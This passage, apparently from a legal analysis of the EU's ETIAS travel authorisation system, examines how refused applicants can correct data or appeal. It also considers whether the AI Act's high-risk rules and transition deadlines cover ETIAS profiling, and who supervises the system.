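They also fear that the Central Unit will receive so many of these requests that it passes them to the National Units without considering them. Article 55(4) gives it a pretext, since it requires the Central Unit to contact the responsible National Unit within 14 days when it has evidence of an error, and gives the National Unit a month to check. An applicant who chose the Central Unit for convenience could then end up waiting for a National Unit. This is a prediction about a service that has not opened, and Article 64 requires the unit that receives a request to examine and answer it. But the Regulation gives both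 bodies the same task without saying which requests each should handle.

If Frontex refuses the correction, the traveller can complain to the EDPS and then go to the Court of Justice; if a National Unit refuses it, the traveller can turn to that country's data protection authority and courts. The rules on erasing ETIAS data are still changing, and in March 2026 the EDPS (2026) commented on a further Commission draft.

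Few people may use this route. According to an official evaluation that Karaiskou and Vavoula cite, people asked to see their VIS data only a few dozen times from September 2011 to the end of 2015, and asked for corrections or deletions even less often. However, the VIS was not yet in use everywhere. In a survey by the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency, only 11% of about 570 visa applicants said the application form had told them how the authorities would process their data. Karaiskou and Vavoula suggest that some people also fear a request will count against them next time.

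Correcting the file can help a traveller whom ETIAS has confused with someone else, or whose old record should have been deleted, but it does nothing for Marta, because everything in her file is true. She disputes the conclusion that the authorities drew from her age, job and city, and she can contest that only by appealing or applying again.

### Appealing or applying again

Article 37(3) gives every refused applicant a right to appeal in the member state that took the decision, under that state's national law, so deadlines, costs and the type of appeal body will vary. EU law requires only that the procedure be no worse than for similar domestic claims and that it not make the right impossible to use in practice.

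If Portugal refused Marta, she would have to appeal there from abroad, probably with a Portuguese lawyer, and the dates of her three-week visit would very likely pass before the ruling. If another country's negative opinion caused the refusal, she would, according to the form, have to appeal separately in that country. The Court of Justice accepted a similar split in *R.N.N.S. and K.A.*, when it held that the refusing state's courts could not review the substance of another state's objection. A national judge also cannot strike down a screening rule, because only the Court of Justice can declare an EU agency's act invalid. A Portuguese court could annul Marta's refusal, but it would have to refer the question to the Court of Justice to have the indicator that flagged her removed.

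For many people a new application will be more practical. It costs €20, and Article 37(4) forbids an automatic refusal because of an earlier one. But if Marta gives the same truthful answers while the same indicator is in force, her application will trigger the same hit. To improve her chances she needs to know what worried the official, so she depends on the reasons given in the first notice.

### A better refusal notice

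Karaiskou and Vavoula credit the Commission with making the ETIAS form better than the visa form that the Court criticised. The ETIAS form shows when a refusal follows from either of two kinds of SIS alert, names any member state that gave a negative opinion, and has a compulsory box for reasons. The visa form still has 17 tick-boxes, four of which could conceal a profile hit once the VIS starts profiling, and its space for "additional remarks" appears to be optional.

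They propose different notices for the two kinds of refusal. After a database hit, the notice should at least name the system that held the data, an idea they credit to the EDPS's comments on the Commission's draft in *Draft Commission Implementing Decision laying down standard form for refusal* (2021). The official should also name the country that entered the record, unless the rules of that system prevent it. This would take little effort and would be useful, because the mistake is usually in SIS or another database, and correcting only the ETIAS file would leave the mistake there to produce another hit.

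After a profile hit, the notice should explain in plain language how the algorithm generally works, why it produced this hit, and which facts and legal rules the National Unit relied on. The official would not have to reveal the indicators. Marta's notice might state that an automated comparison had linked her application to a raised risk of overstaying, that she had sent no proof of a job to return to, and that her bank statement did not cover three weeks in Lisbon. She could answer each point with a document.

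She still could not tell from such a notice whether the profile was discriminatory, because she would need to know which traits it combined and how it affected other groups. The proposal would help her show that she is not a risk, but to challenge the profile itself, she would need the access to evidence that paragraph 211 guarantees in court. They also ask for guidelines for dividing correction requests between the Central Unit and the National Units.

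None of this would require a new regulation, since officials could put the information in the existing box. Article 93 obliges the Commission to issue a practical handbook for ETIAS, but the handbook is only a recommendation. Karaiskou and Vavoula found it unclear whether it would cover refusals based on profiles.

Riehle (2025), in *Protecting Applicants' Rights Ahead of ETIAS Launch*, reports that the ETIAS Fundamental Rights Guidance Board has issued a note on the right to an effective judicial remedy, which the EDPS announced in November 2025. The note covers clear reasons, access to files and transparency when a decision relies on algorithmic profiling. By December, national authorities and EU agencies were examining it. The board includes representatives of the EDPS and the Fundamental Rights Agency, but Frontex's *ETIAS Fundamental Rights Guidance Board* describes its mandate as to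 appraise, recommend and support. It cannot make a National Unit give a fuller reason than "illegal immigration risk", though a court applying *R.N.N.S. and K.A.* could.

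## Do the AI Act's high-risk rules cover ETIAS?

The remedies in the ETIAS Regulation and data protection law mostly help after an official has refused someone's application. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, could add duties that apply earlier. It requires the bodies that build and use high-risk AI systems to manage risks, provide for human oversight and register the system. But it applies only to AI, and it is unclear whether ETIAS will use any.

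### Filtering queries or AI?

Frontex has denied that the ETIAS risk assessment involves any form of AI, and has insisted that its screening rules are "filtering queries" rather than algorithms. Vavoula (2024) reports this in *Algorithmic Accountability Through the "Human over the Loop"*, citing a 2022 article by Derave, Genicot and Hetmanska. Vavoula agrees with Zandstra and Brouwer, who replied that Frontex's position contradicts the legislation and creates confusion that obstructs scrutiny.

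Article 33 of the ETIAS Regulation uses the word "algorithm", but as Vavoula notes, none of the laws governing the EU's migration databases uses the term "AI". Frontex could therefore be right to reject the label "AI" even if it is wrong to reject "algorithm".

The AI Act defines an AI system as one that "infers" from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The definition, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the current text, does not require the system to keep learning once in use. Recital 12 excludes software that only executes rules written entirely by people. A rule that flags every waitress in her twenties from one city would probably fall outside the definition if officials chose the traits themselves.

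AI need not involve machine learning, however. In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the digital omnibus on AI. The amendment added a list of AI technologies, used to designate the bodies that certify AI systems. The list includes expert systems, which reason from knowledge that people have written down. A screening rule that weighed many traits against one another to produce a risk score would therefore be harder to dismiss as just a filter.

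Vavoula's main evidence concerns the CRRS, the store of anonymised statistics that will help the ETIAS Central Unit find risky groups. According to a non-public 2022 eu-LISA report, AI tools in the CRRS could search past data on overstays and refusals of entry for characteristics that risky travellers share. A Europol and Frontex working group also suggested, in a 2021 report, using AI to analyse the CRRS for risk assessment.

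These reports show that the agencies have considered using AI, but not that they have decided to. The law provides for the CRRS itself, which will produce some statistical reports automatically under fixed rules and let users customise others. Neither kind of report needs AI. Vavoula reasonably concludes that "all options are open", but her claim that the CRRS is likely to use AI tools goes beyond the evidence.

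She also takes the AI Act's special deadline for the databases as a sign that they contain AI, since the deadline would otherwise be odd. A simpler explanation is that the EES, according to eu-LISA, will use machine learning to match faces and fingerprints, neither of which ETIAS collects. The deadline therefore suggests that legislators expected AI somewhere in the databases, but it is weak evidence that they expected it in ETIAS.

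### Would the AI count as high-risk?

If the screening rules did use AI, they would almost certainly be high-risk. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses (Annex III) includes, in point 7(b), AI that public authorities or EU bodies use to assess a risk posed by a person who intends to enter, or has entered, a member state. These include security, irregular migration and health risks, the three kinds ETIAS will assess. Point 7(c), on examining applications, covers asylum, visas and residence permits but not travel authorisations, so the high-risk classification would depend on 7(b).

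Article 6(3) exempts systems on the list if they pose no significant risk of harm, for example because they do not materially influence decisions. Vavoula thinks the CRRS might meet two of its conditions, one for tools that detect patterns in earlier decisions without replacing human assessment and one for tools that perform a preparatory task. But a system that profiles people can never be exempt. She concludes that the CRRS should always count as high-risk, because it will assist the profiling in ETIAS.

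However, assisting profiling is different from performing it. The AI Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which is the automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person. The CRRS may hold only anonymous data. Vavoula relies on this later in the article when she argues that the CRRS escapes data protection supervision because its data are not personal. If she is right about the data, a tool that only searches them cannot be profiling anyone under the Act's definition.

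Suppose an AI tool finds in the anonymised data that people with the same combination of traits as Marta, the hypothetical waitress, overstay unusually often. Staff at the Central Unit turn this finding into an indicator, and an ordinary filter later compares Marta's form with it. The AI assessed a group without processing Marta's data, and the filter that flagged her does not use AI. Point 7(b) might cover neither step if read literally, even though the AI's finding led an official to review her file.

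A court could avoid that result by treating the tool and the filter as one system whose purpose is to assess applicants. This reading would be most convincing if the tool's findings passed into the screening rules with little human work in between. The exemption for preparatory tasks also suggests that legislators thought Annex III could cover preparatory tools, since an exemption would otherwise have been unnecessary. A provider would also struggle to show that a tool that helps determine whom ETIAS flags has no material influence on decisions. Vavoula's conclusion is therefore defensible, but the ban on exempting profiling is not enough on its own to establish it.

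Whether the high-risk rules apply depends largely on what the AI tool does. In a 2020 report, eu-LISA suggested that AI could analyse correlations among the risk profiles, or detect deviations and propose a review of the indicators. Both uses concern groups and raise the problem just described. The report also suggested using models trained on past ETIAS data to help verify hits. Such a model would process a particular applicant's data to assess a match, which is much closer to both profiling and the uses covered by point 7(b).

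### Who checks the classification?

Under the AI Act, the provider first decides whether an exemption applies. The provider is the body that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it into service under its own name. For ETIAS this would probably be eu-LISA or Frontex. In Verfassungsblog's *Regulating AI at Europe's Borders* (2024), Vavoula predicts that providers will treat most AI systems in migration as not high-risk. The European Parliament had wanted providers to notify an authority and give their reasons, but the final law left this out. Providers must still document their assessment, register the system and give the assessment to an authority on request. The omnibus kept the duty to register but shortened the entry.

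Providers of high-risk migration systems also check their own compliance, without an outside certifier, before putting a system into service. Vavoula objects that this gives them too much discretion. The objection is reasonable, but it applies to most of the Act because, according to the omnibus, biometric systems are currently the only ones on the Annex III list for which outside certifiers have a role.

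Vavoula also objects to secret registration, fearing that the public may never have full information about AI in the CRRS. Under Article 49(4), high-risk systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a non-public section of the EU's database of AI systems. Only the Commission and the competent authorities can see these entries, which need not describe the training data or summarise the assessment of the system's effect on fundamental rights.

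An entry could state that ETIAS uses an AI tool, who provides it and what it is for without revealing any risk indicators. The usual argument for secrecy, that travellers could manipulate their answers, is therefore weak here. The entry would also settle the dispute over whether ETIAS uses AI.

### The 2030 deadline and the digital omnibus

Even a clearly high-risk system may have until 31 December 2030 to comply with the Act. Article 111(1) sets this deadline for AI systems that are components of the EU's large migration and security databases, including ETIAS and the CRRS, if they are placed on the market or put into service before 2 August 2027.

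Vavoula calls this phasing-in "understandable" in her Verfassungsblog post, because the EU is still connecting the databases to one another. The Commission's original proposal would have left the databases outside the Act, and Parliament pushed for the phased approach. Its defenders can add that eu-LISA designed much of this technology before the Act existed, and that the technical standards for complying with it are late. The case for phasing in the rules is weaker for ETIAS than for a database already in use, because documentation and testing are usually easier to build in before launch than to add afterwards.

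The omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, left Article 111(1) unchanged but postponed the duties for high-risk systems on the Annex III list from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The databases therefore now have about three years longer to comply than new high-risk systems, down from more than four.

The databases now get little special treatment compared with other public bodies' systems. Under the amended Article 111(2), high-risk systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply if they enter service before 2 December 2027. The databases' deadline is only five months later, and their cut-off for qualifying is four months earlier.

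Klurman (2026) reports in *EU delays ETIAS ‘visa’ system, again* that the ETIAS launch has been delayed until 2027 at the earliest, so an AI component could easily miss the August cut-off. The table assumes that the component is high-risk.

| When the AI component enters service | When it must comply |
|---|---|
| Before 2 August 2027 | By 31 December 2030 |
| From 2 August to 1 December 2027 | From 2 December 2027 or by 2 August 2030, depending on how courts read Article 111(2) |
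| From 2 December 2027 | From its first day in service |

The middle row is uncertain because Article 111(2) applies to systems "other than the systems referred to in paragraph 1". If those words exclude every component of the databases, a component that starts operating in October 2027 gets no transition period. If they exclude only components that met the August cut-off, that component can use the transition period for public authorities.

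The deadline probably depends on when the AI component itself entered service, since the heading of Article 111 refers to AI systems already on the market or in service. If ETIAS opened in June 2027 without AI and Frontex added a pattern-finding tool in 2029, the tool would have to comply at once. But the CRRS also serves other databases, so a tool could enter service there before August 2027 and keep the 2030 deadline even if ETIAS opened later.

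That deadline could still apply if ETIAS opened after the cut-off. Article 111(1) also covers systems already "placed on the market", which can include products a company has supplied commercially but nobody has used yet. If a contractor delivered an AI tool in July 2027, eu-LISA could argue that the tool met the cut-off even though ETIAS had not opened. A further delay to ETIAS would therefore make an earlier compliance deadline more likely, but not certain.

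None of these transition periods applies to the practices the Act prohibits, which include using AI to predict, based solely on profiling, that a person will commit a crime. Vavoula mentions this ban when discussing a tool for detecting multiple identities, but it could also matter for ETIAS. An AI screening rule that flagged people as likely terrorists because of their age, nationality and job would come close to the prohibited practice. The EU could answer that an official assesses every hit, but the official may have no other evidence that the applicant is dangerous. The ban would not cover profiling for overstay or epidemic risks that involve no crime.

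### Could Marta use the AI Act?

The Act gives individuals two rights that might help a refused traveller. Under Article 86, a person can ask the body using a high-risk system to explain the system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. This right applies if the decision is based on the system's output and significantly affects the person in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation would give Marta much of the information missing from the ETIAS refusal form.

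She would face several obstacles. If AI had only helped design the indicator, the National Unit could say that it had not based its decision on the output of a high-risk system. If Article 111(1) covered the component, the Unit could say that the duty to explain did not yet apply. Article 86 also does not apply where EU law restricts the right to an explanation or already provides it elsewhere.

Marta's location may also be a problem. Under Article 2, the AI Act applies to affected persons "located in the Union", and she would be applying from outside it, as most ETIAS applicants will. She could reply that the Act also binds authorities in the EU that use AI, and that point 7(b) expressly protects people who only "intend" to enter. It would make little sense to classify a system as high-risk because of its effect on people abroad and then deny them an explanation. But the wording could be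 read that way, and a court would have to decide.

Article 85 is easier to use but offers less. Anyone, such as Marta's sister in Lisbon or a charity, can complain to a market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act, if they have grounds to think that someone has broken it. The authority must take the complaint into account in its work, but Article 85 gives it no power to overturn Marta's refusal. Vavoula welcomes complaints from individuals because they can reduce the imbalance of power between migrants and the state. However, to have grounds for a complaint, a person needs some reason to believe that ETIAS used AI, which they cannot get from the non-public register.

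### Who would supervise the system?

Vavoula puts much of her hope in supervisors because individuals can find out so little. She calls them the "human over the loop", as opposed to the official "in the loop" who decides a particular case. The EDPS supervises the central ETIAS system and the EU agencies that use it, while national data protection authorities supervise their own countries' use. They must audit ETIAS at least every three years, and they coordinate through a committee of the European Data Protection Board.

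Vavoula argues that supervisors should also look for discrimination. In its ruling on airline passenger data, the Court of Justice said supervisors could examine the profiling criteria and databases. If the same holds for ETIAS, the EDPS could inspect an indicator that Marta will never see and test how it affects different groups.

The ETIAS Fundamental Rights Guidance Board could help the EDPS decide what to inspect. The EDPS and Frontex's fundamental rights officer both sit on this advisory body, which has access to the Central Unit's audits. Parliament originally proposed an ethics board, but legislators weakened the idea and gave the board no power to carry out its own audits. Vavoula suggests that members could use what they learn there to prompt proper inspections by bodies with that power.

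The AI Act adds market surveillance authorities, which can demand access to personal data and other information. The EDPS fills this role for AI that EU bodies use, and the omnibus confirms that the role does not pass to the Commission's AI Office. Vavoula expects data protection authorities to fill it for national migration authorities. They have experience with the databases but are short of staff and relevant expertise. The omnibus may also help national equality bodies, since market surveillance authorities must now give them the AI documentation they need for their work without undue delay.

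Vavoula claims that the CRRS will be entirely unsupervised until 2030 and become "a black site". She argues that data protection supervisors cannot examine it because its data are anonymous, and that the AI Act will not yet apply. In the Verfassungsblog version, she writes more cautiously that the CRRS "may" go unsupervised.

The cautious version is better because turning travellers' records into statistics is itself processing of personal data, so the EDPS can check how eu-LISA does it. The EDPS can also ask whether the results are anonymous, which they may not be if a table combines nationality, home city, age and job and some groups contain only a few people. Personal data are involved again once an indicator is compared with an application. The gap is therefore the stage in between, when a tool searches the statistics and suggests which groups look risky. An error there could affect thousands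 of applicants, and a supervisor limited to data protection might see only the finished indicator.

The gap could end earlier than Vavoula expects if the tool enters service after August 2027. It could also last beyond 2030 if courts decide that a tool working only on anonymous data does not assess a person, because most of the high-risk duties would then never apply to it.

Vavoula's proposals do not depend on how the courts answer that question. She wants data protection authorities to supervise continuously, through specialised units that work only on the large databases. The Fundamental Rights Agency would train the units' staff, who would seek help from lawyers, academics and civil society where needed. They would observe how officials collect and use data at borders and elsewhere, instead of relying on periodic audits. The law already permits this because it requires audits "at least"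 every few years and sets no maximum frequency.

Vavoula is sceptical about relying on logs, the records of who used which data and when. Connected databases could generate billions of them, and they show a mistake only after it has happened. She suggests following particular people's data through the systems to check whether each authority handled the data lawfully, or tracking what particular users do. Supervisors might even need their own AI tools to cope with the volume of logs. For ETIAS, following a sample of flagged applicants from the indicator to the final decision would be especially useful, because it would show how often officials disagree with a hit.

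All this would cost money that the authorities often lack. The group that coordinated supervision of SIS has complained in a letter about insufficient funds and staff, and Vavoula adds that enforcing the GDPR takes up most of the national authorities' attention. She finds it worrying that the EU can spend millions building these systems without reserving a share for the people who supervise them, and suggests funding at EU level. One occasion to raise the issue is the report that the Commission must make under the AI Act by 2 August 2028, which must cover, among other things, whether national authorities have the money, technology and staff to enforce the Act.
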